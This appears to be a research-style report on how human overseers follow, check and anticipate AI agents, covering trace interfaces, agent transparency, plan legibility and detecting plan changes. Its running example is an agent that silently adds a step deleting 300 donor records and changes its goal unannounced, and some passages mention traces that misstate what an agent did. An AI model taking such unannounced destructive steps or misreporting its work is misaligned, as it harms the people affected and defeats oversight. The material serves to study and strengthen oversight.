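These results weakly favour the outcome-based summary. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgements, so 39% is nine wrong answers and 65% is 15. Each design also had its own set of three tasks, and the Flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Participants spent longer on the Specification and turned to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation summary). One complained that the context was "very torn apart". The Specification may have worked partly because it was hard to follow, so people went back to the evidence.

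The third study compared the ordinary trace directly with a new interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with each. The new interface added requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, with a suggested limit of five minutes per task.

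Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around their averages. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The pooled standard deviation was about 1.34 and J about 0.96, so g = 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34, or 0.85. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with the new interface would be higher than about 80% of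 those with the ordinary trace.

Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer were faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Over all tasks, the gain in speed was small (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). Most of these estimates are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it.

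The new interface saved participants some time but did not help them catch more errors. The published averages imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with it, the same number as with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers.

The new interface also made participants' confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, participants were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). A manager could have used that doubt to decide which answers needed a second look. With the new interface, the figures were 4.82 and 4.71, so participants were about equally confident in both cases.

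### From a reasonable process to a right answer

Half of the participants in the second study accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct. Another thought that he or she could have followed a similar process.

The conclusion does not follow, because a right answer needs more than a sensible plan. The agent must also carry out each step correctly and make choices that suit the user, and the trace must describe the steps accurately. The charity's plan looked sensible, and "Look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare with the annual pass" is a good plan for the aquarium task. But the aquarium plan looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

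Comparing the agent's process with one's own is particularly misleading. A person who looks up the prices will discover that the youth price is missing and stop to think about it. People who trust their own procedure are counting on noticing such things along the way. Someone who reads the agent's plan afterwards sees the same steps but hasn't come across anything that would have raised a doubt.

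A reasonable-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because wrong answers can come from such processes too. Suppose an agent produces 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its process looks reasonable for 95 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Of the 175 answers with a reasonable-looking process, 95 are right, or 54%, which is barely better than the 50% for all answers. If only ten of the wrong answers had a reasonable-looking process, the figure would be 90%, and the overseer would have good grounds for accepting those answers. The evidence is no stronger when the agent is more accurate. If 95% of its answers are right, and reasonable-looking processes are as common among right and wrong answers as in the first case, seeing one raises the figure to just under 96%.

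The inference is therefore sound when wrong answers usually come from visibly bad processes. A spreadsheet meets this condition because the software calculates every formula in the same way, so someone who has checked the formula and its input data can trust the total. An agent's run also meets it if the overseer has independent evidence that each step worked, and only the plan remains in doubt. The inference fails when the agent plans well but gets details wrong, as happened in the recipe and aquarium tasks.

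People do catch errors in an agent's process when they look at it. One participant in the second study spotted a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *From Review to Reuse*. They built a system that turns a finished run into a graph of connected steps, and asked 20 regular users of agents to judge whether runs had succeeded. Participants always saw the instruction, the agent's progress and the output. When they also had the graph, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with seven of 23 without it.

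The graph helped most when the error affected its shape. One run should have written a list of books to three sheets, but its graph had only two branches. All five participants who saw the graph judged this run correctly, compared with four of six who didn't. In another run, the instruction had mixed up which news articles should go to which destination. The share of participants who judged that run correctly rose from one in six without the graph to five in six with it. The graph helped less when the error was in the content. One agent screening job applicants accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. Three of six participants caught this with the graph, and two of six caught it without.

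Every run in this experiment contained an error, so a graph that merely made people suspicious would have produced the same scores. Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, because participants with the graph also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it. These results are compatible with the Flowchart's poor showing because the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared having no detailed record with having a graph in which participants could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. The other study compared the Flowchart with two other kinds of summary, and all participants could also open the full trace.

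Wu and colleagues also recorded how participants reached their verdicts. Those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten sessions, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Participants who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the instruction, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Careful people may be both more likely to compare sources and better at finding errors, so comparing sources may not fully explain their accuracy. But it provides evidence that a step had its intended effect, which looking at the process does not.

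### Short summaries, full traces and lists of assumptions

A summary of an agent's actions must leave out details, and a capable agent's mistakes are likely to be in those details. A full trace includes them but takes so long to read that people skim it or give up. On average, participants in the second study ranked the full Magentic-UI trace as their least favourite of the four displays, but the eight who were also asked which display best supported checking ranked it first.

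Linking a summary to the trace is a partial solution, since readers can go straight to the passage that supports a statement. With these links, every participant in the third study used the text trace at some point, compared with half in the second study. But they did not find more errors, and many checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

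The list of assumptions was the most promising part of the design. Six of the 12 participants in the second study praised it, and two used it to find errors. It helped because an assumption such as "Assumes that the family does not live in Washington" names an alternative the agent did not pursue. A description of actions shows only the path the agent took, so readers have to think of the alternatives themselves. The overseer is also well placed to check this assumption because the family knows where it lives, while checking whether the agent visited the right page requires the agent's records.

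The ticks beside the requirements, by contrast, gave people someone else's verdict, which could be wrong. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace described it as met, even if it had not been. A false statement in the trace therefore became a green tick, which is more persuasive and quicker to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The third study tested ticks, assumptions and links together, so it cannot show which of them helped or harmed.

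A list of assumptions can mislead too. One participant in the third study concluded that the results were correct because the plan, requirements and assumptions all seemed sensible, which is the same faulty inference applied to a new display. A list may also look complete when it isn't, although two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions. People wrote the lists in these studies, but in everyday use a model would have to write them. Sun and colleagues tested a similar skill by deleting requirements from a program's description and asking models to identify which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covered. The best model scored 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both omissions and false alarms.

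Even an incomplete list can reveal an important choice. Sun and colleagues added a review step to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed because the software reused an old response and never contacted the service. Codex mentioned this only with the review step, when it told the user that the connection was still untested. Five selected cases cannot show how often such a step would help or how many false alarms it would raise. In the donor run, though, a single line would have let anyone at the charity who knew its donors see the problem without opening the trace: "Assumes that records with the same email address belong to the same person."

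## Anticipating what the agent will do next

Even with a list of the agent's assumptions, the overseer must work out what will follow from them to stop the emails in time. This is projection, the third of Endsley's levels. People do it by predicting from a mental model, which here is a working idea of what the agent is trying to achieve, what information it uses and what it will do without asking. The charity's overseer might reason that the agent works through its steps in order and has only the count check left before the emails, so it will write to the donors as soon as the check passes.

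A written plan saves some of the effort of anticipating an agent's actions because it lists what the agent expects to do. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen any results, and it may change the plan partway through.

### Actions, outcomes and weak points

An overseer may want to predict the agent's next action, the outcome of the run, or where the agent is likely to go wrong. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at the others. Once the count check has passed, anyone who has read the charity's plan can predict that the agent will email the donors next. Predicting that 240 people will get no statement requires facts about the donors that the plan does not contain. Predicting where the agent is likely to go wrong requires knowledge of its habits. An overseer who had learned from earlier runs that this agent checks its work against its own files would have doubted the count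 check before it ran, even without knowing about the couples.

Knowing the weak points especially helps a person who cannot read the whole trace, because it narrows where to look. People gain this knowledge slowly. Hildebrandt, again following Endsley, separates transparency during a run from explainability, which helps people build a model of the system afterwards. On this view, staff benefit during today's run from seeing the plan, and can prepare for the next run by reviewing why last month's failed. If the charity switches to an agent with a different model, its staff may have to relearn some of this.

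### Predictable and legible behaviour

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people tend to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the example of making coffee. Someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee expects them to pour beans into the grinder, and someone who sees the beans go in infers that the colleague wants coffee.

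Making a movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. Suppose a robot is reaching for a green object next to a red one. The straight path is the predictable one, but for part of the way the hand could be heading for either object. If the hand swings out on the side away from the red object, its path is less expected but reveals the target sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa express this with a cost, C, that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path:

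predictability = exp(−C)

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. To model legibility, they assume that the observer compares the possible goals using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is high when the movement so far lies on an efficient route to that goal. A movement is more legible the sooner the true goal becomes the most probable one. Predictability and legibility conflicted in experiments with novice observers, as they do in theory. Exaggeration helped only up to a point, after which the robot's path became so odd that observers grew less confident about what it was doing.

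In the donor run, the line "remove duplicates before import" is predictable but not legible. The agent could be aiming to delete repeat entries for the same donor, which is harmless, or to leave one record per email address, which is its actual aim. Suppose the overseer is 90% sure of the harmless aim and expects an agent with either aim to write this line 60% of the time. Because the line is equally likely under both aims, reading it leaves the overseer 90% sure of the harmless one.

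Now suppose the agent had written "delete 300 records so that each email address appears once". The overseer might expect that line 30% of the time from an agent with the actual aim, but only 2% of the time from one with the harmless aim. The probability of the harmless aim falls to

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.375

or about 38%. The clearer line is also the less expected one for an agent with that aim (30% against 60%), just as the robot's curved path is. Predictability can even be a drawback, since a harmful step that looks like routine tidying gives the overseer no reason to look closer.

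The comparison with robots has limits. An observer has time to work out the goal of a reaching hand, but a deletion is over in an instant, so the agent has to make its aim clear in the wording of the step, before it acts. The cost function is also harder to specify for an agent's plan. Dragan and Srinivasa already regard finding the cost function that each observer has in mind as a key challenge for robots, where path length is at least available as a measure, and a line of text in a plan has no comparable measure.

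### The agent transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model in 2014 that sets out what an agent should show so that people can follow and anticipate it. They called it the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, describe its three levels, each of which supports one of Endsley's. Applied to the step that deletes the charity's records, the levels might look like this:

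- **Level 1** covers what the agent perceives and is trying to do: "The import failed. Making every email address unique."
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning: "The new database accepts only one record per address."
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is and what remains uncertain: "7,700 records will import and 7,700 people will get a statement. Not checked: whether each address belongs to one person."

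The level 3 message would give an overseer who expected nearly 8,000 statements a reason to stop the run. But an agent's projection can only reflect what it has taken into account. An agent that treats each address as one person may well write "every donor will get a statement" and report no uncertainty.

An overseer who knows something the agent does not may still benefit from agent transparency. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted. As transparency increased, participants performed better and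 trusted the agent more, without a rise in workload or response time.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of displays based on the same model. Trust increased with transparency but did not increase further when the display also showed uncertainty. This may be appropriate, because learning what an agent is unsure of should sometimes make people more cautious.

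### When more information did not help

Wright and colleagues found that adding information can undo the benefit of an explanation. In their first experiment, 60 people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and six wrong, and participants had to accept or reject each one. They also received messages from their commander, some of which reported that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

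The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only RoboLeader's suggestions, the second also saw the reason for each, and the third also saw the reason and how many hours old the underlying information was.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right decisions (of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 | 1.9 |
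| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 | 3.9 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 | 6.2 |

Participants who saw only the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Those who also saw reasons accepted about a fifth, probably because they could work out from the reasons which of the commander's messages to check. If RoboLeader's reason was to avoid fog, a participant could recall whether the commander had reported that the fog was gone. Participants who saw the age of the information as well as the reasons trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only reasons, yet accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to ambiguity, because a participant who read that a report was four hours old had to decide whether that made it wrong. Workload ratings and eye measurements did not differ reliably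 between the groups, so there is little evidence that the extra text overloaded people.

Projection scores, based on questions about what would happen to the convoy, rose with each addition to the display. The evidence for this trend is weak because scores varied widely within every group and the overall difference narrowly missed significance. The group with the highest average projection score also made worse decisions than the group with the second-highest. Foreseeing what lies ahead on a route apparently differs from recognising that an agent's advice about it is wrong.

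A second experiment also gave participants information about the alternative route. Reasons then made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the age of the information was again associated with poorer performance, and also with faster decisions. A reason therefore seems to help most when people know a fact they could compare it with but would not otherwise think to make the comparison. One example is a charity worker who knows that many donors are couples but has never thought about their email addresses.

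Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to early 2021 and found similarly mixed results. In the nine that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. Only two experiments found that workload increased. The reviewers conclude that transparency shows promise where people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work, without adding to their workload. Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports the same pattern for automatic collision avoidance, where transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

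Some of the experiments in the review suggest why the results vary. When a robot explained that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision", people's awareness did not improve, perhaps because they could have guessed the reason from the obstacle it had just mentioned. In nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators rated their awareness higher when messages included which equipment had failed and why. Separate screens listing everything a plant-wide automatic system was doing did not help, and operators noticed fewer irregularities in the plant when they had these screens.

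These findings should be applied to AI agents with some care. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the experiments measured awareness in different ways. In one experiment, transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but not by SART. Most of the agents also had narrow jobs, such as choosing a route or assigning vehicles.

### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge the plans of an agent built on a language model, and whether taking part in its work helps. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which later models have long since surpassed. It wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm, in a simulated environment.

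The researchers divided the 248 participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent began, one could approve or correct each action as it came up, one could do both, and one could do neither. All four groups did the same six tasks, and the agent's original plan had a flaw in three of them. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

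The published figures for the 63 people who could do neither show how little their trust depended on what the agent was about to do:

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
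| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Across all four groups, trust in a plan had a correlation of only 0.06 with the plan's quality and a stronger one, −0.29, with how risky the task felt. He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

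The currency plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial. To predict the failure, they needed a mental model of the agent that included the rule, and they had to think to apply it, but they did not need to know anything about currency trading. Even after the agent had finished, about half of the people in the fully automatic group trusted the result.

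He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated when participants trusted plans rated 5 and distrusted all others. By that standard, calibration was poor on the three flawed plans and good on the three sound ones, as would happen if people trusted nearly every plan. The standard is also weak because a plan's rating didn't always match how often it worked. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake, although that plan usually worked, and trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement, although that plan almost never worked.

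### What taking part changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits helped a little with the currency task, raising correct results from none to between 10% and 13%. But participants also damaged good plans. When the agent carried out the alarm plan automatically, it succeeded in 95% of cases if participants had left the plan alone and in 75% if they had been able to edit it.

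Editing did not help people tell good plans from flawed ones, and on the alarm task they became worse at it. It also made them less confident in the plans, and they reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Lower confidence might have been useful if it had mainly concerned the flawed plans, but the calibration scores don't show that it did.

Taking part in the execution had a clearer benefit on the Japan trip task. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who had not edited the plan, correct results rose from 6% to 23% when they could check each action. On the other tasks, checking actions did not significantly change how often the result was correct, and it did not improve people's judgement of the results. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly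 worse at judging whether it had succeeded (correlation −0.20).

All three flawed plans belonged to the tasks that people had rated as riskier in a pilot study, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of risk. Participants also could not return to the plan once the agent had started, so they could not fix a missing step they noticed later. Their involvement might have helped more without that restriction.

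### From the plan to the action

He and colleagues also found that of 717 runs in which the final plan had the top rating, 235, or about a third, still ended with a wrong result. In 115 of these, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In another 114, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong kind of action in only six. The plan was therefore a good guide to which tool the agent would choose, but not to whether it would use the tool correctly.

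Newer models probably make fewer invalid calls, and an agent that works in a loop can read the error message and try again. Wrong details are a greater worry for an overseer because the action goes through without an error. The link between plan and action may also be looser in current agents, which can take more than one action per step and add steps along the way. This helps them recover from problems but makes their actions harder to predict from the plan.

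Stated reasons raise a similar problem. RoboLeader's reasons were part of the experimenters' design, so participants could take them as the real basis for its suggestions. A language model generates its reasons as text, and its later actions may not be consistent with them. An overseer can still treat a reason as a prediction. "The new database rejected them" implies that the agent would have kept the 300 records if the database had accepted them, but it doesn't indicate which records the agent will treat as duplicates next time.

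He and colleagues propose showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what a step would lead to before they approve or edit it. They did not test the idea. The charity's agent would have had to show this preview during the run, because the deletion was not in the original plan. Beside "remove duplicates before import", the preview would have shown a command to delete every record with the same email address as an earlier one. If the software had also counted the matching records, the overseer could have asked who those 300 people were before the agent deleted their records.

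## Noticing that the plan has changed

A preview can warn overseers only if they look at the new step. The charity's overseer had read a six-step plan, and nothing prompted anyone to reread it when the agent added a seventh step. Agents often revise their plans, and most revisions don't matter to the overseer. The overseer has to notice that the plan has changed and recognise whether the change matters.

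### Kinds of plan change

Plans can change in at least six ways, and one revision may combine several of them.

| What changes | Example from the donor run |
|---|---|
| A step's details | The agent gives the exported file a different name. |
| Which steps exist | The agent adds a step or drops the backup. |
| Dependencies | The emails no longer wait for the count check. |
| A subgoal | "Import every record" becomes "import one record per email address". |
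| The scope of the goal | The agent starts tidying the volunteer list as well. |
| Permissions or helpers | The agent obtains administrator rights or starts a second agent to write the emails. |

A plan change is structural if it alters which steps exist, how they depend on one another, what goal they serve or what they may affect. Every row except the first normally meets that definition. The deletion of the 300 records falls into two rows because the agent added a step, which appeared in the trace, and replaced a subgoal without writing down the new one. An overseer who compared the two lists of steps would find the added step but would have to infer the new subgoal.

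Changes in detail can be hard to tell from changes in structure. Suppose an agent plans to pay a £2,000 invoice to Hill Printing, but after reading an email about new bank details, it changes the payee to Hale Printing. The plan's goal, steps, order and dependencies stay the same. The change is still structural because it alters what the payment step may affect, since the money will now go to a different business.

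The definition of a structural change needs a limit, because even renaming a temporary file alters what a step affects. It could count only changes that affect people, accounts or records the overseer does not already expect the step to touch. A new payee would then count, but a renamed file in the agent's own working folder would not. This definition does not clearly cover changes in amount. Paying Hill Printing £20,000 instead of £2,000 involves the same two accounts, but any treasurer would want to know. Designers therefore have to specify which details matter, because software cannot infer them from the plan's structure.

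### Plan distance

Researchers in automated planning write programs that work out sequences of actions, and they have long needed a way to compare an old plan with its replacement. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a replacement should stay close to the original. Their measure of the difference, as Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, restate it, counts the actions that appear in one plan but not the other:

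distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan

The harmful change in the donor run adds one step, the deletion, and removes none, so the distance is 0 + 1 = 1. If the agent had split the column mapping into separate steps for names, addresses and gifts, it would have removed one step and added three. The distance would be 1 + 3 = 4, even though the result would be the same. The size of a change therefore doesn't show its importance, and an overseer who reviewed only revisions with a distance of two or more would read about the columns and skip the deletion.

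The score for the payment depends on what counts as the same action. Talamadupula and his co-authors compare actions together with the objects they involve, so paying Hill and paying Hale are different actions and the distance is 2. Comparing only the type of action would give a distance of 0, because both plans contain "pay".

The measure also ignores order. If the charity's agent emailed the donors before checking the counts, the plan would contain the same six actions, and the distance would again be 0. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, proposed a measure that takes account of both the order of the actions and the outcome expected from each plan:

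proximity = 1 − α × plan difference − (1 − α) × state difference

Both differences range from 0 to 1, and α sets their relative weight (0.5 by default). The plan difference is the number of missing and extra actions, taking order into account, divided by the total number of actions in the two plans. The state difference is the share of facts about the world that would end up different.

Even this measure rates the harmful deletion as closer to the original plan than splitting the column mapping. The deletion has a plan difference of 1/13, or 0.077. If each of the 8,000 records counts as one fact, whether it reaches the new database, the deletion's state difference is 300/8,000, or 0.0375, and its proximity is 0.94. Splitting the column mapping has a plan difference of 4/14 and a state difference of zero, for a proximity of 0.86. The deletion scores higher because the measure gives every fact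 equal weight and most of the records survive.

The commitments other people are relying on are a better guide. Talamadupula and colleagues represent these as conditions that a new plan should still satisfy, with a penalty for each one it breaks. If the charity has promised every donor a statement, the deletion breaks 240 commitments and the split breaks none. In tests on simulated warehouse tasks, they found that similarity between plans was a poor substitute for keeping commitments. But someone has to list the commitments in advance and find a way to check them. The charity, for example, would have to compare the people in the old database with the list of recipients before the emails go out.

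An overseer can then use the dependencies between steps to decide where to look for harm. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent's choice between repairing a broken plan and writing a new one. When an action fails, every later action that relies on it needs checking. In a plan of n steps where each depends on the one before, a failure at a random step means checking (n + 1)/2 steps on average, counting the failed one. If the steps are independent, only the failed one needs checking. The same reasoning applies to a changed step. The import, the count check and the emails all use the file that the deletion shortened, so an overseer should check how the deletion affects each one. The dependencies don't identify which change is harmful, since splitting the column mapping would affect the same three steps.

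The model also penalizes each changed action, because overseers and other agents rely on the existing plan. As language models make new plans almost effortless to produce, that penalty becomes the only reason to keep an old one. But a penalty per action has the same flaw as the distance measure, and would be four times as large for the split as for the deletion. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the model on people.

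An agent that repairs its plan leaves less to reread than one that replans from scratch. In one set of tests by Fox and colleagues, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. The charity's agent made this kind of repair, but a single new line in a familiar plan is easy to overlook.

### Why people miss changes

People are bad at noticing changes, even when they are looking for them. In a typical experiment on change blindness, participants see two versions of a picture with a brief blank screen between them, and may take a long time to find a prominent difference. Without the blank screen, the movement would draw their attention to it. People can also miss something they are watching when their attention is on something else. In a well-known experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla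 suit walk through the game.

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) explains why finding changes without help is demanding. The observer has to remember the earlier situation in detail, but people store few details that they don't need at the time. The observer also has to match items in the old situation to items in the new one. In a numbered plan, inserting a step renumbers every step after it. If the new step comes before an import at step 4, the import becomes step 5, and a line-by-line comparison makes it look as if several steps have changed. Interruptions make changes even harder to find, because the overseer didn't see the change happen and remembers less of the earlier plan on returning.

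Pilots have a related problem when automation changes what it is doing. An autopilot has several modes, and the same control or reading can mean different things in each. A mode error occurs when someone acts as though the system were in a different mode. An automation surprise occurs when the crew expects one behaviour and gets another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who did much of the research on both, found them even in experienced crews. The main causes are poor feedback, incomplete mental models and complicated links between systems.

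In July 2013, the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was landing a Boeing 777 at San Francisco and expected the autothrottle to maintain its speed. Earlier in the approach, he had selected a mode that made the aircraft begin to climb. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed. The only direct sign of this change was a word on the instrument display. The crew noticed too late how slow and low they were, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers.

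The pilot changed the mode as a side effect of another action. Someone overseeing an agent can cause the same kind of surprise. They may send a short correction in the middle of a run, expecting the agent to change one step, and not realise that it has rewritten the rest of the plan.

Event segmentation theory, proposed by the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and his colleagues, offers an account of when people do notice a change. According to the theory, people follow an activity by using a mental model of the current event to predict what comes next. When the predictions start to fail, they update the model and experience a boundary between events. In experiments, viewers press a button whenever they think one meaningful part of a film has ended and another has begun. They tend to agree on where the boundaries are, and they remember what happens there relatively well.

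If the theory also holds for people reading traces, the charity's overseer would probably have felt a boundary when the import failed, since everyone expected it to work. But many people would predict "remove duplicates" after an error about repeated email addresses, so the most harmful step of the run would not have felt like a change. That would be a reason to show plan changes at the point of failure, while the overseer is already revising what they believe. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments mostly used films of everyday activities, where a viewer sees continuous movement and does not have to interpret an agent's description of its work.

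### A list of changes against instant replay

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John tested ways to help people notice changes in a simulation of naval air defence. Participants watched a map of moving aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft descending suddenly or turning towards their ship. The researchers' tool, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), detects these changes and lists them in a table beside the map. Each row gives the time, the aircraft and what changed, and selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map.

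Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* summarises two experiments. In the first, participants with only the map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task. With 40 aircraft on the map, people using CHEX identified changes 80% faster than people without help. A table with no link to the map also improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft brought no further benefit. The circles all looked alike, so they showed where a change had happened but not what it was.

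*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, reports the second experiment in detail. Thirty-five people, split among five displays, each monitored about 50 aircraft through three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 significant changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. One group could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

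| Display | Significant changes reported | Time to report a change made during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 23 seconds |
| Map with instant replay | 60% | 32 seconds |
| Map with CHEX table | 100% | 10 seconds |

The times exclude the interruption itself. Replay was worse than no help because it took time to watch and people still had to spot the changes themselves. Participants kept using it anyway, about 30 times per scenario, until the end of the experiment. Adding markers to the replay raised detection to nearly 80%. Another group, which had permanent markers and no replay, missed few changes but made more errors than any other group because they often had to guess what had changed about a marked aircraft.

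People without help missed as many as 48% of the changes that occurred while the screen was blank, but they also missed 30% of those that occurred while they were watching. An overseer who watches continuously may therefore still need a list of changes.

These percentages should not be expected to hold for agents. An aircraft symbol moves across a crowded map, while a line in a plan stays in place and an overseer can reread it. Each display was also tested with only about seven people, although the differences between displays were large. The most important limit is that the experimenters had defined which changes were significant, so the software could identify them exactly. Smallman and St. John studied only how to present significant changes and set aside how to detect them. With an agent, detection may be the harder part, since a complete list of changes would give three new rows to the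 split column mapping and only one to the deletion.

The replay result is relevant to agents because participants in the first study of Magentic-UI wanted more visual aids, such as video summaries, to help them assess the agent's work quickly. A sped-up recording of the donor run would show the deletion only briefly, among dozens of other actions. A CHEX-style row could instead read "Step added before import: delete 300 of 8,000 records", and selecting it could show the deleted records and the later steps that use the shortened file.

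From this work, St. John and Smallman derived four principles for helping people catch up:

1. Software should detect changes, because people are poor at finding them without help.
2. It should notify people unobtrusively, since an alert can interrupt more important work or cover the information they need.
3. It should give an overview that people can sort, so that they can look at urgent changes before trivial ones.
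4. It should keep the main display uncluttered but make the details of each change easy to reach.

The second and fourth principles can conflict with the need to convey information quickly. A pop-up message covers part of the screen and shows little until opened, while details placed on the map are easy to see but soon clutter it. The right balance depends on the task. People supervising a simulated mission who had to catch up on team messages did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until needed. An overseer returning to a run might also want new steps marked in the plan itself, but prefer a list at the side while watching live.

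St. John and Smallman suggest detecting changes with simple "trip wires" based on an analysis of the task. For the charity, a trip wire could flag any new step that deletes records, sends messages, moves money or grants access. It would flag the deletion but not the column mapping. Unless it checked what was being deleted, it would also flag many harmless deletions, such as an agent removing its own temporary files.

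### Replanning inside one step in Magentic-UI

A list of plan changes can include only the changes that are written into the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replans at two levels. A lead agent, called the orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as a web browsing or coding agent. The orchestrator reviews progress after every round, and if it decides the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

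The specialised agents can also change their approach without returning to the orchestrator. Each can take several actions within a step and try another method after an error. The coding agent, for example, can rewrite a failing program up to three times. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more in a step than its description implied. The median plan had only two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, so a single step could include many actions. When a step is complete, the interface collapses its actions under the step's heading, which doesn't show whether the method has changed.

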